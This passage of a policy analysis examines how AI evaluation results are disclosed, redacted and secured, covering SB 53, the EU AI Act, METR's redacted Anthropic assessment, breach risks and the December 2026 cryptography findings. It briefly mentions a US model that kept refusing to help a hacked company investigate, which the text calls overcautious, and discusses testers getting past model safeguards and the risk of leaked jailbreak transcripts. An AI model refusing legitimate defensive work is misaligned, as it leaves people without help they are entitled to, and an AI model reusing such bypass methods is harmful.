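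If Congress required approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, it could try to make disclosure a condition of approval, as it did for pesticides, but courts might not accept that exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop, and it distinguished Monsanto's case because pesticides are dangerous. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients for the state, which could then publish them, even though tobacco, too, is dangerous. A frontier model with expert hacking skills seems closer to a pesticide than to raisins, but the requirement would be easier to defend if Congress limited disclosure to what officials need to judge the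 danger and kept the rest confidential.

### California and the European Union

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. Nobody has to show that a particular report contains a secret, so the protection is broader than FOIA's. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

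SB 53 lets developers decide first what to redact from the documents they publish themselves. They have to keep the full text, so the attorney general could check a suspicious redaction in an investigation, but no office routinely compares the two versions.

A legal exemption also doesn't prevent accidental disclosure. In the litigation that led to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a charity found that the California attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on its website.

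Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary to assess the risk, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. American law has no general equivalent of the duty to delete. The EU's founding treaties also bind its officials to professional secrecy after they leave office, whereas the US Trade Secrets Act seems not to cover former federal employees.

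The European rules are less protective in one respect. An EU institution can withhold a requested document to protect commercial interests only if no overriding public interest favours disclosure. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's highest court rejected a drug company's argument that its entire clinical study report was confidential. The company had to show specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it. If the courts took the same approach to Model Reports, a developer would have to show how disclosing each passage it wanted withheld would cause harm.

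### The free-speech objection

Companies can also object to having to write the report at all. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, with an exception for purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's products, such as ingredient labels. The dispute over AI reporting is about how much of a safety report this exception covers.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed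 not to enforce them.

A statement that a model broke into a network on seven of twenty attempts seems much closer to an ingredient label than to a position on hate speech. A statement that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable is less clearly factual, and a developer that thinks such risks are science fiction could argue that SB 53 forces it into a debate on the state's terms. In November 2025, while an appeal continued, the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but not one requiring them to publish their emissions. This is consistent with treating the two kinds of statement differently, but it is weak evidence because the court gave no reasons.

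Requirements to report only to an agency have a stronger legal position. Governments could hardly collect taxes or supervise banks if every mandatory form were an unlawful demand for speech, and a company that reports privately does not have to deliver the state's message to its customers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stressed that the Commission was the only audience.

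But a disclosure law may still violate the First Amendment if the reports are kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the state on request. California argued that the assessments were confidential. The court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only reader, and it held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge which lawful speech was harmful. It added that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A duty to report a model's hacking ability or the theft of its weights avoids the problem the court identified, but a duty to report how well a model persuades voters might not.

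xAI has combined the free-speech argument with Monsanto's. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law both compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough.

These rulings give legislators a reason to prefer confidential reports to public ones. A law that requires developers to send the details to an agency instead of publishing them is less likely to fail in court or to count as a taking of trade secrets, but it leaves the public relying on the agency's judgment.

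### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even when a company invites scrutiny, the public may have to rely on evaluators' judgment. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

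A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

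METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other AI companies move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

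The missing evidence matters because the published evidence is inconclusive. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptical reader of the public data could believe that little had changed. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of material that readers can't see, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

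The redactions also removed the analysis a government would most want for planning, which is whether Anthropic's researchers are about to run into a bottleneck. The acceleration may fade if they are and continue if they aren't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the loss of this analysis but accepts the redactions if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. That is a fair point in the company's favour, because no law required it to let METR in, and a rule that evaluators must publish everything would probably have meant no assessment.

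### Sound reasons and convenient ones

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to make faster progress. This is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress. If one kind of change to training accounts for most of a company's gains, a rival that learns this will put its computing power into the same kind of change. That would also concern anyone worried about the speed of AI development.

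The trade-secret argument is much weaker for conclusions than for methods. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It is hard to see how a rival could have gained more from "about two" than from "less than two". The difference did matter to the public, because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's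 early-warning threshold.

Other facts are sensitive for more than commercial reasons. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Rivals would want that figure, and so would anyone checking whether the company spends as much on safety as its statements suggest. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic dropped the check to keep the figure from rivals or to avoid that scrutiny.

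A company that has published one measure of how much AI helps its research can't easily claim that every such measure is a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic disclosed an average fourfold gain in its staff's productivity from one of its models. If a company publishes flattering figures and withholds less flattering ones of the same kind, protecting itself from competitors is probably not its only reason.

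Disclosures that help competitors can also benefit the public. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies learn from one another mainly through published papers and reports, since legal and social barriers make private exchanges difficult. If one company finds a better way to monitor its models, the public gains when the others copy it. The small commercial advantage a developer might lose by publishing the method is a poor reason to keep it secret. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

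In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this. A reader who had only the company's summary of the survey could not have found the miscount. Anthropic does not redact everything it can, and it made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it had the right to veto or cut the review. However, that review relied only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets to remove.

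An evaluator is well placed to judge a redaction because it has seen the redacted text. But METR could not overrule Anthropic, and it noted that if it criticised redactions, it could lose access to companies in future. A government that can demand documents does not face that risk. The AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, but only for models on the European market, so the reports might not cover the internal research that METR studied.

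Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company declined, saying that public disclosure of the redacted material could accelerate other developers. On December 4, 2026, Byrne replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that this was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to refuse to show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. His logic is sound, but Anthropic could still fairly ask how the committee would keep the report secret, since Commons committees can publish the evidence they receive. The company might offer to let members read the report at its offices, as Illinois allows developers to do with auditors.

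US chemical law handles secrecy claims more systematically. Since 2016 the EPA has had to review nearly all claims that a chemical's identity is secret and at least a quarter of most other secrecy claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, and companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies secret. An AI regulator could adopt similar rules with a much shorter time limit, perhaps a year. It would need reviewers who can distinguish trade secrets, such as training methods, from results that are merely embarrassing, and most people with that expertise work for AI companies or used to.

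## Security risks of holding dangerous findings

Some evaluation results could hurt people outside the AI industry if they leaked, whereas a leaked trade secret costs the developer money. If a report finds that a model can help a novice with part of the work of making a biological weapon, a novice who reads it learns which model to use. Attackers can learn where to start from a report on where safeguards fail or from transcripts of successful attacks.

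These results stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A way around a model's safeguards is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it, which took Anthropic about three weeks for Fable. A software flaw is useful to them until the owners of affected machines install a patch, and some take years. Nobody can patch biological knowledge, so a government has the most reason to limit copies of biological results.

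### What a thief would gain

A government might hold a summary of the findings, detailed records of the tests, or access to a model with its safeguards removed. The summary would do the least harm if it leaked. A thief who learned only that a model succeeded in seven of twenty hacking attempts would know the model was worth stealing, but to use it would still have to steal it or wait until it was sold.

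Detailed records would do more harm if stolen because they contain methods that worked. A thief could reuse the successful prompts on any released model with the same safeguards, or repeat the attack on a real network that resembled the test network. The damage would be limited mainly to what the testers had tried.

Access to the model without its safeguards would usually do the most harm, because the thief could ask for attacks the testers never thought of. The worst leak would be a stolen copy of the weights, which the thief could pass on to others. A government that tests models only on the developer's servers can't leak the weights, because it has no copy of them.

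This ranking can change if even one record describes something severe enough. Leaking a complete method for a catastrophic attack would be worse than an attacker getting an afternoon's access to a model that might not rediscover it.

### Many secrets in one place

The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 could make federal systems a target because they would concentrate sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats. Agencies could have access to models from several developers. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, which holds a list of flaws that attackers can still exploit until repairs are ready.

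Storing copies of several developers' most dangerous findings in one government office can make it much more likely that thieves get all of them. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance per year of having these findings stolen, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that all five sets are stolen in the same year is 0.05^5, or about one in three million. If each developer also gives a copy to one government office with the same 5% chance of a breach, the chance that thieves get all five sets in a year rises to about 5%, and the expected number of stolen sets nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49.

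The 5% is invented, and real breaches are not independent, because the same foreign intelligence services would attack all six targets. But in this example, a breach of the government office would still be the most likely way for all the findings to be lost at once, even if the office were ten times as secure as the developers. The risk also grows with the number of copies inside the government. If eleven agencies each kept the findings and each had a 5% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 43%.

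Cooperation with the government could also make the developers' own copies safer. The memorandum President Trump issued three days after the order directs defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this help could include joint testing and technical support. In the example, halving each developer's risk would offset about half the expected losses the government's copy adds.

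### Breaches at agencies and at AI companies

Agencies and companies have both lost sensitive material, or left it where others could take it.

| When | Holder | What intruders took or could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in 2015 | Office of Personnel Management | Background-check records on 21.5 million people |
| 2016–2017 | NSA | Hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published |
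| 2020 | Commerce Department and Treasury | Email, reached through corrupted updates to SolarWinds software |
| 2023 | Commerce and State Departments | Email, including the Commerce Secretary's and about 60,000 State Department messages |
| January 2024 | CISA | A system with chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses; no sign of copying |
| 2020–2023 | Microsoft | 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords, which its AI researchers left exposed online; no known theft |
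| 2022–2023 | Google | More than 500 confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers, copied by an engineer |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Details of its technology from an internal staff forum |

The NSA's loss is the closest precedent for the theft of a dangerous finding. One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows, and The Washington Post reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The fix had been available for two months by then, so records of an attack can remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the flaw.

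The law had required the chemical plants to send CISA accounts of their own weaknesses, much as AI developers now send risk summaries to California. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies that the intruders might have done so.

Foreign spies stole email from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, in 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 breach, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins. The email was on Microsoft's servers, and the federal Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft also develops frontier models and has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the breach counts against both governments and developers as holders of dangerous findings. It is weak evidence about how well CAISI protects models, because the centre can run its tests on classified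 systems, which are much harder to reach than office email.

The table is not enough to judge whether agencies or companies are safer, because agencies have to report major breaches to Congress, whereas companies can often keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 theft in April of that year but did not tell the FBI, and the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The companies' true record is therefore probably worse than the public one. Both agencies and companies also face stronger attackers now than at the time of the incidents in the table. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the signatories of an August 2026 letter on cyber defence predicted that AI models would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

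A developer that shares a finding still has its own copy, so a government deciding whether to ask for the finding should consider how much risk a second copy would add and how much officials would learn from having it.

### Ways to hold less

Officials who test a model at the developer's offices don't have to keep dangerous records at their own offices. But the developer controls the machines and could watch which tests the officials run, which would expose a classified benchmark. Officials may also be unable to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers will get. Britain had this problem with the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. From 2010, staff with security clearances examined the company's equipment at a centre in Banbury that Huawei owned and British officials oversaw. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that staff could not confirm that the source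 code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. An AI developer could give officials a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Officials would also need a way to take the fingerprint of the model on sale, to compare the two.

A developer could instead send a short report and show officials the details only in person. This protects the transcripts well but makes them slow to read. If 300 attempts produced 20 pages of transcript each, an official who read a page every two minutes would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all. In practice the official would read a sample. Without the developer's permission, the official also couldn't search the full set by computer for signs of cheating, or ask a colleague to check a passage a month later.

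Classified channels give the best protection against outside thieves, because the networks are separate from the internet and everyone on them has passed a background check. They don't stop insiders such as Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance who copied a large number of NSA documents before he left the United States in 2013. Classification also means fewer people can challenge a mistaken result, and it can keep a finding from the engineers who have to fix the fault.

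Suppose NSA testers get past a model's safeguards with a method they learned by spying on a foreign hacking group. They can explain the method to a manager at the company who has a security clearance, but the engineer who maintains the filter has no clearance. The manager can tell the engineer only that the filter is weak in some broad area, so the engineer can't reproduce the failure or tell whether a change has fixed it. The NSA then has to test every new version itself, while customers keep using the faulty one.

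Repairing a flaw while keeping it secret is harder still when the software is widely used, because the people who write the repair may be volunteers in several countries. Once they publish it, anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what the flaw was. Intelligence agencies often deal with such problems by writing a second version of a report that leaves out the source and can go to people without clearances. For AI, that version would have to include enough of the failed test for an engineer to repeat it, and someone who understands both the intelligence and the model would have to write it quickly.

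Deleting records early limits how much can be stolen in a single theft. If material arrives steadily, an office that keeps records for 30 days holds about 3% of what it would hold if it kept them for three years. The risk falls by less than that, because the newest records are the most likely to describe faults that nobody has fixed. Early deletion also makes it harder to compare successive models or to prove later that a developer misled officials, and US agencies may destroy records only on schedules that the National Archives has approved. A government could avoid some of these problems by keeping only digital fingerprints of the transcripts and having the developer store the transcripts themselves for several years. If a dispute arose, officials could demand the transcripts and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them.

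Access logs, which record who opened which file and when, interfere with oversight the least. In 2023 the State Department discovered the theft of its email because it had paid for detailed logs and written a rule to flag unusual access. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft. But logs only help if somebody reads them, and by then the thief may already have taken the files. If the developer keeps the logs, it can also see which results interest a regulator, so the government should keep the logs of what its own staff read.

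For most evaluations, a government could keep the summary, run its own tests on the developer's servers, and leave the full transcripts with the developer, who would be required to preserve them. Tests built on classified material require bringing the model to the government instead, and the extra risk is easier to justify for so few tests.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The talks behind the December disclosure began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether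 all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research.

The companies and the government kept this secret for months, and much of it then came out within a week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum encryption, the new kind meant to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On Wednesday the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected cryptography in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

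Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move. Some people outside the AI companies had information they could not share. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a briefing but wrote in a post that "we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

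Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on Thursday that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. His account suggests that the NCSC heard the news from Washington, even though UK AISI tests both companies' models. The NCSC also kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Outsiders could not tell whether the two governments judged the danger differently or were advising different kinds of organisation.

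That day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

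The companies' joint statement on Saturday did not mention a pause. Anthropic announced that the companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Since the Times and Axios had both reported a request for a pause, the companies probably received one in some form, but it is unclear how firm it was or how much research it covered.

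Withholding the details had drawbacks for defenders. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation in their absence, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat.

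People could also easily confuse the secret findings with the research Anthropic had published on Monday. The published research concerned post-quantum encryption, which is the remedy for the secret weaknesses. A hospital that mixed up the two, for example, might have put off its needed upgrade to post-quantum encryption.

The secrecy also concealed less than the companies and the NSA may have hoped. By Thursday the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai also quotes, had inferred from the NSA's advice which kinds of algorithm were probably affected. He may have been wrong, but a foreign intelligence service could make the same inference and use it to direct its own research.

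Still, the companies had an unusually good case for withholding the method. An organisation can adopt the new encryption standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas a software company can't repair an ordinary flaw without knowing what it is. Not knowing the method would mainly prevent organisations from deciding which systems to upgrade first. A leak could also do harm that no upgrade would undo. As the NSA's notice pointed out, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption protects only the messages sent after the change.

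### Why research results are harder to share than scores

A developer can give officials a useful test score while keeping the transcripts on its own premises. Checking a mathematical attack, however, gives more people access to it, because the method is most of the evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how researchers check such work. If the attack is complete, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK that Anthropic published in July, the finder can send the code for anyone to run. If the result only makes an attack somewhat faster, checking it may take a computer-verified proof, and human experts still have to confirm that the proof establishes what its authors think it does.

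Officials could sometimes check that an attack works without learning the method, by encrypting a message with a fresh key and asking the company to read it. This test would not help with a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but leaves it impossible in practice, because the company couldn't read the message. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, might help there. In March 2026 Google researchers used one to support an estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a widely used kind of cryptography, without publishing the design of the attack.

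Keeping a model unreleased is also less effective at containing a research result than a dangerous capability. The weaknesses in cryptography were in the mathematics before either company looked, and anyone else with a good enough model might find them. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that secrecy may not last long, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

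Security researchers usually report a flaw to the product's maker first and publish it after a fixed period, which is 90 days at Google's Project Zero. That would be too short for a flaw in a cipher, because a cipher has no single maker and replacing one across the internet takes years. The companies and the government could still agree on dates to review the secrecy, which may otherwise continue long after most important systems have switched to a new cipher.

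Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, welcomes careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, and that people can trust a cipher only if it has survived serious attempts to break it. She acknowledges an interest in the subject, as she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

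Others agreed with her after reports that the NSA was considering restrictions. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers could leave Americans and their government more exposed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts said much the same.

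Their argument is strong against a long pause, because defenders would lose their lead if foreign laboratories kept working. But it doesn't address the intelligence officials' fear of theft. A rival that might have needed two years to find an attack could steal it in a day, and every month of further research gives a thief more to take. A pause of a few weeks while a company moves the work to more secure machines therefore seems reasonable, provided both sides agree in advance when it ends.

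The NSA may have had little choice but to ask. Under the executive order that governs classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Mathematics that a company discovers with its own model and money does not obviously qualify. If a small team at the company did further research on the NSA's behalf, the results might qualify. The engineers who have to replace the affected cryptography by mid-2027 could then need security clearances to learn what was wrong with it.

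## Who else sees the results, and how independent the recipient is

The US government keeps much of its own AI testing secret, as well as what companies tell it. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic announced that CAISI had tested the model's old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Customers deciding whether to trust the model had to rely on the seller's account of CAISI's findings, because officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its reviews.

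### The halt to CAISI's reports

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of June 9, 2026, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

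The concern is reasonable for some findings, such as which model helps most with a pathogen. But the instruction covered CAISI's model reviews in general, including reviews of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. A review of a DeepSeek model contains no American developer's secrets. Publishing it could still be dangerous if it explained how to misuse the model, but CAISI could leave that part out.

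The halt was supposed to last until the government had carried out the order. The agencies finished their framework in August, but in November ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing. Scale AI, not the government, published some results that autumn from the chemistry test it had built with the centre.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The public can't read the rules for early access to models either. White House staff briefed companies on the new framework on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. Some details leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".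 A company with the third-best model on the market might not know whether its model is covered.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Officials had also told the companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

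Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues over government secrecy, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The other defendants are the Treasury, the White House science office and the part of the Commerce Department that issued the Fable order. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime." It seeks the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the way officials decide who gets early access. It stresses that the group isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

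Protect Democracy argued that these records would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few weeks or months. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over what they could by September 30. The two sides instead reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request.

On October 30 the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records:

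| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Under the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 1 protects classified information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

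The claim that the framework is classified is surprising. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that just because things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or the document mixes secret passages about the benchmark with ordinary procedure. The government may also have classified it after the request arrived, which its rules allow only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If only some passages are secret, FOIA normally requires an agency to release the rest. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part for release. That is hard to believe, because the framework sets the rules for a voluntary scheme whose outline the president had already published.

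Exemption 5 also fits the framework badly. The deliberative process privilege covers documents written before a decision, and courts generally don't let agencies use it to withhold rules they apply. It is also meant for documents that stay inside the government, but officials have shown the framework to companies. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so it may be the government's better argument. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, says the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the framework do not have executive privilege.

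The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, which would be valuable to competitors. A foreign intelligence service could also use a list of partners to learn which companies hold a powerful hacking model that the public can't get, and then attack the one with the weakest security.

But the description of these messages suggests that developers propose partners from among their own customers, and the government then tells them which ones it has cleared. A White House official had said in July that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. The first message dates from June 25, so officials were clearing partners more than five weeks before the agencies finished the rules for doing so. Companies that want to join have little guidance. The Information's *Confusion Reigns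 Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6. A judge could read the 60 pages in private to check the government's claims, though judges usually defer to the executive branch on what would harm national security. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may receive a framework that the government has already replaced.

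### What Congress has seen

Members of Congress have had to ask for the same rules. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, how a company could present its own technical evidence and appeal, and whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

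The senators argued that secrecy helps China, because customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Fable order, but this is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. They also pointed to the company that OpenAI's models hacked in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because an American one kept refusing to help. This is a real problem, but overcautious safeguards caused it. The senators suggested that companies make their models too cautious because they can't see the government's standards. This is plausible, but the letter gives no evidence for it.

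Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and these were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them. The complaint quotes a senior official who acknowledged that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The administration was therefore asking Congress to protect a programme without publishing its terms or naming its members.

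### Britain's access and its habit of publishing

The White House's September request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models from British testers affected at least one model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to some American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Unlike Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so British testers could not use it as ordinary customers either.

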